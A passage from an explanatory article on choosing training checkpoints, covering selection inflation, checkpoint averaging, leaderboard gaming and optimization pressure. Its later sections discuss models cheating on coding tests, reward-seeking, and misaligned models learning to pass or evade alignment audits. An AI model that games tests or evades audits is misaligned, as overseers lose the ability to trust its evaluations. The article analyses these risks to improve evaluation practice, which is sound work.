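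A mismatch between the evaluation questions and the final tests may explain that reversal. On the control tasks, the evaluation episodes and the final test used the same task. Here, the evaluation questions resembled the training data, while the final tests were other benchmarks, some of them much harder, and a checkpoint that is best at school word problems can be worse than another at olympiad problems.

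But the results are also too noisy to rank the rules with confidence. Each setting had three seeds. The largest gains came on AMC 2023, a test so short that one more correct answer adds at least two points. In one setting, the rule averaged 56.7% on that test with a standard deviation of 4.7, while separate evaluation averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 2.5. For the strongest model trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all the rules led to scores between 75.1% and 75.4% on MATH-500.

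The researchers also chose the cut-off for each model and training set by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks. Their rule therefore used information about the test that the last-checkpoint rule didn't use.

The method also shares some of the faults of other training scores. The answers come from the 100 steps before the checkpoint, so the score of a model that has just collapsed depends partly on answers from before the collapse. In a test on one model, a window of 10 steps gave similar results, and it would reduce this lag. Checkpoints are also scored on different questions, so one can score higher because its hardest questions happened to be easier.

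### When every trial needs a robot

Testing checkpoints on a physical robot requires someone to set up every trial, and a bad policy can break things. An easier alternative is to show each checkpoint recordings of successful attempts and measure how much its proposed actions differ from the recorded ones. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) improves on this method. Its policies learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the problem of choosing a checkpoint is the same.

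Average prediction error treats all deviations alike. A robot can recover from many small ones, but a single large one may make it knock over the cup it was meant to lift. The robot would then no longer be in the recorded situation, so agreement with the rest of the recording means little.

RACE therefore makes two changes. It sets a threshold $\eta$ for each situation, based on how much the recorded actions differ from one another in similar situations. The threshold is tight for placing a lid and loose for moving through open space. A deviation $\delta$ gets the score

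$$w = \exp\!\big(-\max(\delta/\eta - 1,\; 0)\big),$$

so anything within the threshold scores 1. RACE computes this separately for different kinds of movement, such as shifting and rotating the hand, and combines the results into one score $p_t$ for each time step. It then multiplies the scores together as the recording proceeds and averages the running product:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\prod_{u=1}^{t} p_u.$$

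Suppose policy A scores 1 at every step of a ten-step recording except the third, where a serious error earns 0.1, and policy B scores 0.9 throughout. A has the slightly higher plain average, 0.91 to 0.90, but averaging the running product over the ten steps gives A 0.28 and B 0.59. This second score depends heavily on when the error occurs. If A made the same error at the tenth step, it would score 0.91, even if the error still ruined the task.

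In simulation, Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints per run on eight tasks. With held-out demonstrations as the recordings, RACE's ranking correlated at 0.83 with the ranking by actual success, compared with 0.52 for the usual validation loss. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%. In 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, covering two kinds of policy and three tasks for each, RACE also agreed with actual success better than the other measures did.

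A direct test of the central idea compared two ways of disturbing a trained policy that changed its average prediction error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and RACE's score by 1%. Larger disturbances at the critical moment, when the robot lined up a lid with its box, lowered the success rate by 40 points and RACE's score by 53%.

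RACE works best with settings adjusted to each task. With the same settings for all tasks, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69, and finding good settings for a new task may take some of the trials that RACE is meant to save. It also ranks checkpoints without estimating how often they succeed, so Kim and colleagues recommend using it to shortlist checkpoints for testing on the robot.

RACE gives higher scores to policies that stay close to known solutions. This suits imitation learning, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may find a better way to do the task, and RACE would score it lower for being different.

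### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Another option is to average the weights of several checkpoints from the same run:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i.$$

Averaging the checkpoints' weights produces a single network that runs as fast as any of the originals. This can help when noisy updates keep the weights bouncing around a good solution, as in the earlier 50-number example. If the errors of ten checkpoints are independent, their average is about a third as far from the solution as a typical checkpoint. Averaging isn't guaranteed to help a neural network, though. If one checkpoint steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network halfway between them may drive into it.

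Averaging also changes when to stop training. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that a single model can get worse over a stretch of training in which the averaged model improves. The experiments used ordinary supervised learning, mostly classification. On a set of small photographs with about 40% wrong labels, the single model's error was lowest at about epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Between epochs 5 and 50, its error rose while the averaged model's error fell.

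Someone who picks the stopping point by the single model's score, and averages afterwards, will therefore stop too soon. The remedy is to test the averaged model during training and stop at its best score. The table shows test errors for both approaches, where each average includes every epoch up to the stopping point:

| Dataset | Single model | Averaged, stopped at the single model's best | Averaged, stopped at its own best |
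|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, clean labels | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Photographs, about 17% wrong labels | 28.6% | 27.1% | 24.8% |
| Photographs, about 40% wrong labels | 46.8% | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| Satellite images | 43.2% | 42.7% | 39.9% |

The choice of stopping point made no difference with clean labels, but with noisy labels, most of the benefit of averaging appeared only when Ranjan and colleagues chose the stopping point by the averaged model's performance. The averaged model's error also changed more smoothly from epoch to epoch, so a checkpoint is less likely to look best by chance. They saw the same reversal when they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on example conversations.

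PPO's updates are also noisy, so a similar shift is plausible in reinforcement learning, but these experiments don't test it. The closest evidence covered so far comes from Beukman and colleagues, who got a stalled PPO policy learning again by keeping it near an average of its past weights. They used the average to guide training, not to replace the chosen checkpoint.

Averaging would also need more care after a late collapse than on a noisy plateau. If a run collapses halfway through, half the policies in a plain average at the end are ruined, and the average also includes the nearly random policies from the start. Averaging only a recent stretch leaves out the early policies. To avoid the ruined ones, practitioners can run the averaged policy on separate episodes at each possible stopping point, alongside the single checkpoint, and keep whichever scores better, though this doubles the amount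 of testing.

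## How much does picking the highest score inflate that score?

The highest of several scores is usually too high, because a checkpoint can rank first by being good, lucky or both. Selection inflation is the average amount by which the winner's selection score, the score used to choose it, exceeds its true performance. When scores are noisy and the checkpoints are similar, this inflation can be larger than the real improvement gained by choosing among them.

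### The winner's curse

The idea comes from auctions. If several companies bid on an oil field, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to bid highest, so the winner often overpays. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in any decision where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate.

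Suppose a training run yields 20 checkpoints that all have a true return of 1,000. Returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 300, and each checkpoint gets five test episodes, so the standard error of each score is $300/\sqrt{5}$, or 134. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, so the highest score averages about 1,000 + 1.87 × 134 = 1,250, which is 250 points above that checkpoint's true return.

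The inflation grows slowly as the number of candidates increases:

| Equally good checkpoints | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors above the truth | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Average winning score | 1,080 | 1,160 | 1,210 | 1,250 | 1,340 | 1,430 |

### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Real checkpoints differ in true return, so picking the highest score usually helps somewhat. Suppose the 20 true returns vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Each score is the true return plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 134. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2 + 134^2}$, or 167. The highest score is then about 1.87 × 167 = 312 points above the average.

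To see how much of that is real, write $\mu$ for the average true return, $\tau$ for the standard deviation of the true returns and $\sigma$ for the standard error. If both the returns and the errors follow bell curves, a checkpoint with score $S$ has an expected true return of

$$E[T \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(S-\mu).$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Here it is 10,000/28,000, or 0.357. The winner is therefore about 0.357 × 312 = 112 points better than average, and the other 200 points are inflation. With $c_n$ for the multiplier in the table above, the two parts are

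$$\text{real gain} = \frac{c_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{c_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Choosing by score is worthwhile here, since the winner averages 1,112 and a checkpoint picked at random would average 1,000. But reporting the winning score of 1,312 would overstate the winner's average by 200.

The inflation is smaller than the 250 points in the first example because real differences now decide part of the contest. Smith and Winkler found the same pattern, in which the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some wrong numbers from a faulty simulation, but the pattern held.)

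More episodes improve both the choice and the score:

| Episodes per checkpoint | Standard error | Winner's average score | Winner's true return | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 134 | 1,312 | 1,112 | 200 |
| 20 | 67 | 1,225 | 1,155 | 70 |
| 100 | 30 | 1,195 | 1,179 | 16 |

With 100 episodes per checkpoint, the choice is nearly as good as it can get, because choosing with perfect knowledge of the true returns would give 1,187. However, this takes 2,000 episodes instead of 100. Choosing on five episodes per checkpoint and then running only the winner for 100 new ones removes the selection inflation from the score and takes 200 episodes in total. The choice is no better than with five episodes alone, but the winner's new score averages 1,112, with a standard error of 30.

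Smith and Winkler propose a correction that needs no new data. They adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means using the formula above to move each score towards the average. A winning score of 1,312 becomes 1,112. The ranking stays the same if every checkpoint was scored on the same number of episodes, but otherwise it can change. For example, a checkpoint that scored 1,300 on five episodes has an expected true return of 1,107, which is lower than the 1,183 expected for one that scored 1,200 on 100 episodes.

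The adjustment requires knowing how much the true returns vary. Subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores gives an estimate, but it is rough with 20 checkpoints. The bell-curve assumption also fails for a whole training run that starts near zero and climbs, so the calculation works better for a group of late checkpoints.

### Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

Checkpoints saved close together have similar weights, but whether 20 of them count as only a few candidates depends on what they have in common.

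If the checkpoints' errors are similar, the effective number of candidates falls. This can happen when every checkpoint is evaluated from the same few starting states, as in the evaluations by Echevarrieta and colleagues. Suppose the 20 equally good checkpoints form five groups of four, with nearly identical errors within each group. That leaves only five independent draws, and the inflation falls from 250 to 156 points. If instead every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 177 points. The shared part of the error still affects the reported return, because an easy set of starting states raises all 20 scores.

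Inflation gets worse if the checkpoints have similar true returns but are tested on different random episodes. If the standard deviation of the true returns is 50 instead of 100, the winner scores 267 points above average, of which only 33 are real and about 235 are inflation. In the extreme case, testing one set of weights 1,000 times, on five new episodes each time, would produce a best score of about 1,430. Inflation grows with the number of evaluations that have separate errors, even when the policies are alike.

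Training with several random seeds doesn't remove this inflation either. If a researcher takes the best score from each of ten runs, those scores are too high by about 200 points on average, and averaging them leaves that error in place. Adding more runs narrows the error bars but doesn't reduce the inflation.

When two methods are compared, the inflation cancels if their scores are equally noisy and both get the same number of evaluations. But if one gets 100 evaluations and the other 20, the first would appear 86 points better with every checkpoint truly worth 1,000. A method whose returns vary twice as much between episodes would gain more, about 250 points, only because its highest score is further above the true value.

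### Rescoring the same runs under three rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how much the selection rule can matter in language-model training. It compares four methods, two existing and two new, for choosing where to branch a partly written answer so that the model can learn from how the branches turn out. The researchers tried each method on three models, in both maths and programming, for a total of 24 runs. They tested each run every 20 training steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest average score across the benchmarks.

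They then rescored all 24 runs in two other ways. One used the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so a single row of results could combine three different models. The other used the checkpoint at a fixed training budget, regardless of its score.

| Change of rule | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| From the best single checkpoint to each benchmark's own best | +0.52 points |
| From the fixed budget to each benchmark's own best, existing methods | +1.98 points |
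| From the fixed budget to each benchmark's own best, new methods | +1.71 points |

Half of the runs used existing methods, so, going by these figures, choosing the best single checkpoint instead of the fixed one added about 1.3 points. Part of that gain may be real, because choosing the best checkpoint avoids those from after a decline. But luck could also produce a gain this large. In the best maths run of the OLMo model, each average score has a standard error of up to about 1 point from randomness in the sampled answers. That run tested roughly 17 checkpoints, and if all 17 were equally good, the highest score would be up to 1.8 points too high.

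Testing the chosen checkpoints on new questions would separate the two, but the OLMo and Nemotron maths runs saved no checkpoints. Their published scores come from the validation logs.

The main conclusion held because a new method had the highest maths average on all three models under every selection rule. Picking peaks helped the existing methods slightly more than the new ones. Smaller differences depended on the rule. On OLMo maths, one new method led the other by 23.3% to 22.2% under the published rule, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed budget. In programming with the Qwen model, a new method led by 0.4 points under the published rule, but an existing one led at the fixed budget. A lead of a point or less is therefore weak evidence that one method is better unless it holds under more than one selection rule.

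### Many private entries, one public score

The same problem can affect a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 this way before it released Llama 4.

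Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck alone by entering two identical copies of a model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error were about 20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

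Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This 38-point difference is weaker evidence of inflation because one version may be better, though it is better evidence of what a company can gain by testing several versions. The paper's simulation has the same problem because its versions differ in true skill. The paper also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

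Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives. Their main recommendation, which follows from that test, is to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

### A winner that stopped winning

*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example from robotics because it includes a later, wider test of the winning checkpoint. The researchers trained a small network to correct the actions of an existing policy for a simulated two-armed robot. They screened 181 checkpoints from one run on a few scenes from one or two tasks, then tested six finalists on 100 scenes from each of four tasks. The winner succeeded in 89.5% of those scenes.

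The paper states that its confidence intervals describe the uncertainty from testing a given checkpoint on a limited number of scenes. They do not correct for having chosen that checkpoint or for differences between training runs. The final test also included the scenes used for screening, so luck in the early rounds carried over into the final score.

They later tested three of the finalists and the original policy on 200 scenes per task:

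| Checkpoint | 100 scenes per task | 200 scenes per task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 million updates | 86.3% | 83.3% | −3.0 |
| 1.49 million updates | 88.0% | 84.1% | −3.9 |
| 1.73 million updates (the winner) | 89.5% | 83.0% | −6.5 |
| Original policy | 82.0% | 74.6% | −7.4 |

The winner's 6.5-point drop probably reflects harder scenes in the larger set as well as any inflation, because the original policy, which was not selected from the run, fell even more. The other two finalists are a better comparison. The winner fell about 3 points further than they did and ended up last of the three, although the differences between them are small enough to be chance. All three still clearly beat the original policy, so the selection had found a good group of checkpoints, but the order within that group was mostly noise.

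### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The standard remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of data and report its score on another. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*) trained a model to write code that reproduces an image. They split 1,095 new examples into 150 for choosing the checkpoint and studying its behaviour, and 945 for the final results. On the 945, the chosen model's code produced an image 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a model given further training with ordinary GRPO.

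Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, separated checkpoint selection from reporting more widely, for models that work in a computer terminal. They chose each method's checkpoint on 54 to 65 validation tasks taken from the training collections, and reported results on two versions of a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Choosing on so few tasks is noisy and can pick a worse checkpoint, but it can't inflate the Terminal-Bench score. The separation also exposed a failure in one setting, where the checkpoint chosen for GRPO solved 11.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, down from 15.3% before reinforcement learning.

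Li and colleagues repeated the whole Terminal-Bench evaluation three times and reported the standard deviation. They state that it measures how much one trained model's score varies between evaluations. Measuring how much the method's results vary would require repeating the training with different seeds.

A study can also avoid selecting checkpoints altogether. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) compares robot policies only by their final checkpoints, after a fixed number of training steps with no early stopping, so its scores aren't inflated by checkpoint selection. However, a run that collapses just before the end gets a low score, even if an earlier checkpoint was excellent.

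When there is too little data for two good-sized sets, researchers can split it in half, choose on one half and report on the other, then swap the halves. *EgoOddball* (2026), a study of systems that predict robot failures, compares selection rules this way. In another analysis, it uses the bootstrap, which draws many artificial datasets by resampling the original episodes. It repeats the choice of settings in each of the 5,000 draws, so the resulting interval reflects the possibility that a different setting would have won, which an interval computed only for the eventual winner would omit. Repeating the choice doesn't remove the inflation from the winning score, which takes separate data or an explicit correction.

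*EgoOddball* also shows why competing selection rules need to be compared on the same options. After one rule gave a positive result, the researchers applied a simpler, older rule to the same options. Both rules picked the same methods, and the estimated difference between them was zero.

### When a test set stops being held out

A held-out evaluation plays no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. A test meets that definition the first time researchers use it. But if they see a disappointing result, change the reward, train again and reuse the same test, the first result has influenced the new model, even if no test question entered the training data.

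Using the same test repeatedly can inflate a score more than picking the highest of many scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that does this. For example, an attacker could submit 500 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set is right about half the time, and the luckiest scores about 55%. The attacker then keeps the roughly 250 sets that scored above 50% and, for each question, submits the answer that most of them gave. The combined entry scores about 65%.

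The majority vote would still score 50% on new questions. The answer sets that survived were right on about 51.3% of the old questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. Researchers who tune a reward, a prompt and a stopping time on one benchmark can do something similar by accident, because each decision fits a little of the test's noise.

The two well-known defences limit what the test reveals. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so it doesn't report small lucky gains. The procedure in *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

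In practice, picking the highest score has often inflated it less than theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that did best on the old tests also did best on the new ones, and their lead over weaker models grew. If tuning to the old tests had caused the drop, that lead should have shrunk. The researchers instead attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

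*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one set of data, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set.

These results are only partly reassuring for reinforcement learning. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy score is at most half a percentage point, and noise can do little to inflate the highest score. With a single attempt at each of the 30 problems in an AIME benchmark, the standard error can be as high as 9 points, and evaluation on a control task may use only five episodes. Choosing among hundreds of checkpoints with a small test can therefore become misleading after far fewer comparisons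 than choosing among finished models with a large one.

### What a paper should report

A paper should state the selection rule and how many candidates it was applied to, including abandoned runs, other seeds and rejected settings if their scores influenced the choice. It should also state how many episodes or questions each score is based on, and whether every checkpoint was scored on the same ones. Readers can use this information to estimate the likely inflation. When a paper compares methods, it should use the same selection rule and number of evaluations for each.

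The headline result should come from a new evaluation of the chosen checkpoint, on data not used to choose it. For a control task, new episodes with new starting states are enough to remove the selection inflation. For a language model, new answers to the same questions remove only the inflation from lucky sampling. The checkpoint may also have scored well because it happened to suit those questions, and removing that inflation requires new questions.

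A paper should report both the score used to select the checkpoint and that checkpoint's score on a new evaluation, because the difference gives a rough estimate of the inflation. It should also report the score of the last checkpoint, or of one at a fixed budget, to show how much the result depends on stopping at the right time. The paper should state whether its error bars cover evaluation noise, differences between training runs or the selection itself, and whether the benchmark also guided earlier decisions in the project.

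For the example above, one sentence would cover most of this: "The best of 20 checkpoints scored 1,312 on five episodes and 1,110 (standard error 30) on 100 new episodes, and the last checkpoint scored 1,005 on those 100 episodes."

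## Is choosing a checkpoint a form of optimization pressure?

Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is a form of optimization pressure, because it makes high-scoring models more likely than training alone would. A single choice among 20 or 100 checkpoints applies little pressure compared with thousands of training steps. The pressure grows when developers use the scores to design the next run.

To measure it, imagine repeating a whole project many times. Keeping a random checkpoint each time would give one distribution of models, $p$, and keeping the best scorer would give another, $q$. The pressure is the KL divergence between them:

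$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI uses this divergence to measure how much optimization a process has done. The unit is the bit if the logarithms are base 2, and the nat, about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. Choosing a model at random from the top half of the distribution applies 1 bit of optimization, and choosing one at random from the top eighth applies 3 bits.

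This section compares the best checkpoint with a random one rather than the last one. In a run that collapses halfway, the best checkpoint differs greatly from the last, but most of that difference is damage from the collapse, which selection avoids.

### Three bits for twenty checkpoints

Suppose the $n$ candidates are independent and never tie. Give each one a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of all possible candidates that it outscores. For a random candidate, every rank is equally likely. The winner's rank is below $u$ only if all $n$ ranks are, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the ratio $q/p$. The average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$, which gives

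$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The pressure is 2.05 nats (3.0 bits) for 20 candidates and 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) for 100. Taking the best of 20 is therefore about as selective as taking a random model from the top eighth. Because the pressure grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 of them.

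OpenAI could push a summarizing model roughly 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. But that figure describes the model's answers to a prompt, while the 2 nats for 20 checkpoints describe a choice between whole models. Picking the best of 20 answers applies up to about 2 nats of selection to every answer, whereas picking the best of 20 checkpoints applies about 2 nats once, across the model's behaviour on all prompts. OpenAI also warns that equal divergences can have different effects, depending on the method that produced them.

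Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit when the same outcome can come up more than once, though many papers treat it as exact. If there are two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however large $n$ is. Two checkpoints practically never have identical weights, so the formula suits a choice between whole models, but it can greatly overstate the change in any yes-or-no property of those models.

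Choosing one of $n$ checkpoints can make any model at most $n$ times as likely as a random pick would, regardless of how checkpoints from the same run depend on each other. The optimization pressure is therefore at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 checkpoints and 6.6 for 100.

### The same bits limit the inflation

Pressure also limits selection inflation. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that

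$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of checkpoint $i$, $\mu_i$ is its true performance and $T$ is the chosen checkpoint. The random errors in the scores must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mutual information $I(T;\phi)$, in nats, measures how strongly the choice depends on these errors. It is zero if we choose a checkpoint without looking at these scores, for example by using separate data. It is $\log n$ if the $n$ checkpoints are equally good and we choose the one with the highest score.

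In the earlier example of 20 equally good checkpoints with a standard error of 134 points, the bound is 328 points and the actual inflation is 250. A step in Russo and Zou's proof gives a tighter limit. It uses the divergence between the distribution of a checkpoint's score when it wins and the distribution of its score in general. For equally good, independent checkpoints, a winning score is simply the highest of $n$ draws, so this divergence is the best-of-$n$ value:

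$$\text{inflation} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)}.$$

| Equally good checkpoints | Pressure | Actual inflation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 bits | 160 points | 170 points |
| 20 | 3.0 bits | 250 points | 270 points |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 340 points | 360 points |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 430 points | 460 points |

The limit is close to the actual value here because noise alone determines which checkpoint scores highest. Real differences between checkpoints reduce the inflation but not the pressure. If the scores had no error, choosing among 20 different checkpoints would still apply 3 bits of pressure but cause no inflation.

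Choosing less strictly by score also reduces the inflation, but it gives a slightly worse checkpoint whenever the scores reflect real differences. Picking at random from the top five of 20 checkpoints lowers Russo and Zou's bound from 328 points to 223.

### Rare traits and missing ones

Selection can only pass on what the candidates already have. Suppose 1% of independent candidates have some unwanted trait, such as cheating on coding tests. The probability that at least one of 20 has it is

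$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 18\%.$$

The winner therefore has at most an 18% chance of having the trait, and the chance is that high only if candidates with the trait always outscore the rest. With 100 candidates, the limit is 63%. If the candidates aren't independent, the limit for 20 is 20%, but the actual probability may be much lower. For example, if a trait appears in either all of a run's checkpoints or none of them, choosing between them leaves the probability at 1%. If no checkpoint has the trait, the winner won't have it under any selection rule.

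Gradient descent has no such limit, because it changes the model and then samples from the changed model. In the earlier example, answers that reason about the grader succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. If answers that reason about the grader start at 1% of all answers, they reach 28% after 20 rounds and 99% after 50.

The Price equation describes both choosing a checkpoint and training, since each is a form of reweighting. Choosing a checkpoint reweights the possible models once, by a factor of at most $n$, while training reweights the possible answers at every step, so its effects compound.

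*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows how far this can go in 100 updates. The experiment trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs in each condition ended with the model following almost every wrong hint on the test questions. One of three did so when hints were right half the time. When hints were right at most 25% of the time, or there were no hints in training, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the final model's answers.

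Training can also build up behaviour that is practically absent at the start, because a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, whether reward-seeking takes over or dies out depends on its starting probability and the variety of the training tasks. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a plot with both quantities on logarithmic scales.

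### Should developers train on a safety test or hold it back?

This difference matters for tests of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should keep such tests out of training and use them only to reject finished models. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers have many ideas for training an aligned model, but a random idea from their list works only 10% of the time.
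2. They have a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.
3. The test is easy to get around. Any misaligned model that fails it needs only a small change in its weights to pass.

Suppose the developers hold the test back, discard any model that fails and try another random idea. In 1,000 attempts, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. Since 18% of models pass, finding one takes 5.6 attempts on average and applies 2.5 bits of optimization pressure.

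Now suppose they add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Gradient descent can avoid the penalty by making the small change in premise 3, which turns a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. If that happens every time, every model passes and about 10% are aligned, as before. The 50% follows from the premises by arithmetic, but the 10% depends on a judgement about what gradient descent would do, since the premises allow for the penalty sometimes producing an aligned model instead.

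#### Is there an untouched baseline?

Critics reply that ordinary training is never neutral with respect to the test. The training data and rewards already favour some of the behaviour that the test measures, so "not training on the test" is a matter of degree. They also point out that training on a test can change two things at once, and put the comparison in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

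If the test is held back from training, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, or a 50% chance. If training on the test makes it worthless as evidence, the factor of 9 falls to 1. Training on it would still be better if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%.

That could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training, when the model is weak, and if good behaviour learned then tends to last. It's less plausible if the test is applied to a capable model at the end of training. This depends on whether a penalty for failing changes the model's aims or only its answers, which may vary with the stage of training.

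Cost matters as well. Rejecting 4.6 models for every one kept may be affordable for small experiments but not for the largest training runs.

Supporters of holding the test back concede that it helps little when aligned models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of attempts are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. They also accept that real developers don't try ideas at random, but use earlier results to decide what to try next.

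Companies sometimes reject finished models. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. One rejection applies little optimization pressure. If the company later gets a pass, how reassuring that is depends on what it changed in between.

### A pass on the fifth attempt

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy built around such changes. Developers would audit a model with many different methods at several points in training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage, change the training and try again. The "bumpers" are the audits, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

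According to the essay, each repetition of this loop slightly favors models that evade the audits, so a model that finally passes after many repetitions may be evading them rather than aligned. Anthropic considers it plausible that developers with a large and varied set of excellent audits could repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three audits and some bad luck. How many repetitions are safe also depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

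This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which a pass on the fifth attempt is worth as much as a pass on the first. The calculation assumes that developers know the success rate of their ideas and that attempts are independent. But the same people choose all the ideas, and the methods may share a flaw, so several failures are a sign that the whole approach may not work.

To see how much this matters, suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, half of all attempts produce an aligned model, and in the other, none do. As before, 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. The developers keep trying until a model passes.

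| Attempt that passes | Probability that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1st | 75% |
| 2nd | 66% |
| 3rd | 55% |
| 5th | 29% |
| 10th | 2% |

The first attempt has a 50% chance of passing in the hopeful world and a 10% chance in the hopeless one, or 30% overall. The chance that it is aligned and passes is 22.5%, so if it passes, the chance that it is aligned is 22.5/30, or 75%. Four failures in a row have a probability of 6% in the hopeful world and 66% in the hopeless one, so by the fifth attempt the developers are probably in the hopeless world, where any pass is a mistake.

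The early failures are evidence about how hard the problem is. The test is as accurate as before, and no model has learned to evade it. Developers who never give up end with an aligned model 45% of the time, which is better than the 25% they would get by releasing the first model untested. Developers who stop after three failures release a model in 57% of cases, and 69% of those models are aligned.

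A better test helps, but only for a limited number of attempts. If just 0.1% of misaligned models passed, a pass on the fifth attempt would mean a 98% chance of alignment, but a pass on the twentieth would mean less than 1%. Anthropic's suggestion of thousands of repetitions therefore requires both excellent audits and changes to the training that each give a real new chance of success, so that past failures are only weak evidence about the next attempt.

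### Does the trait become likelier as the score rises?

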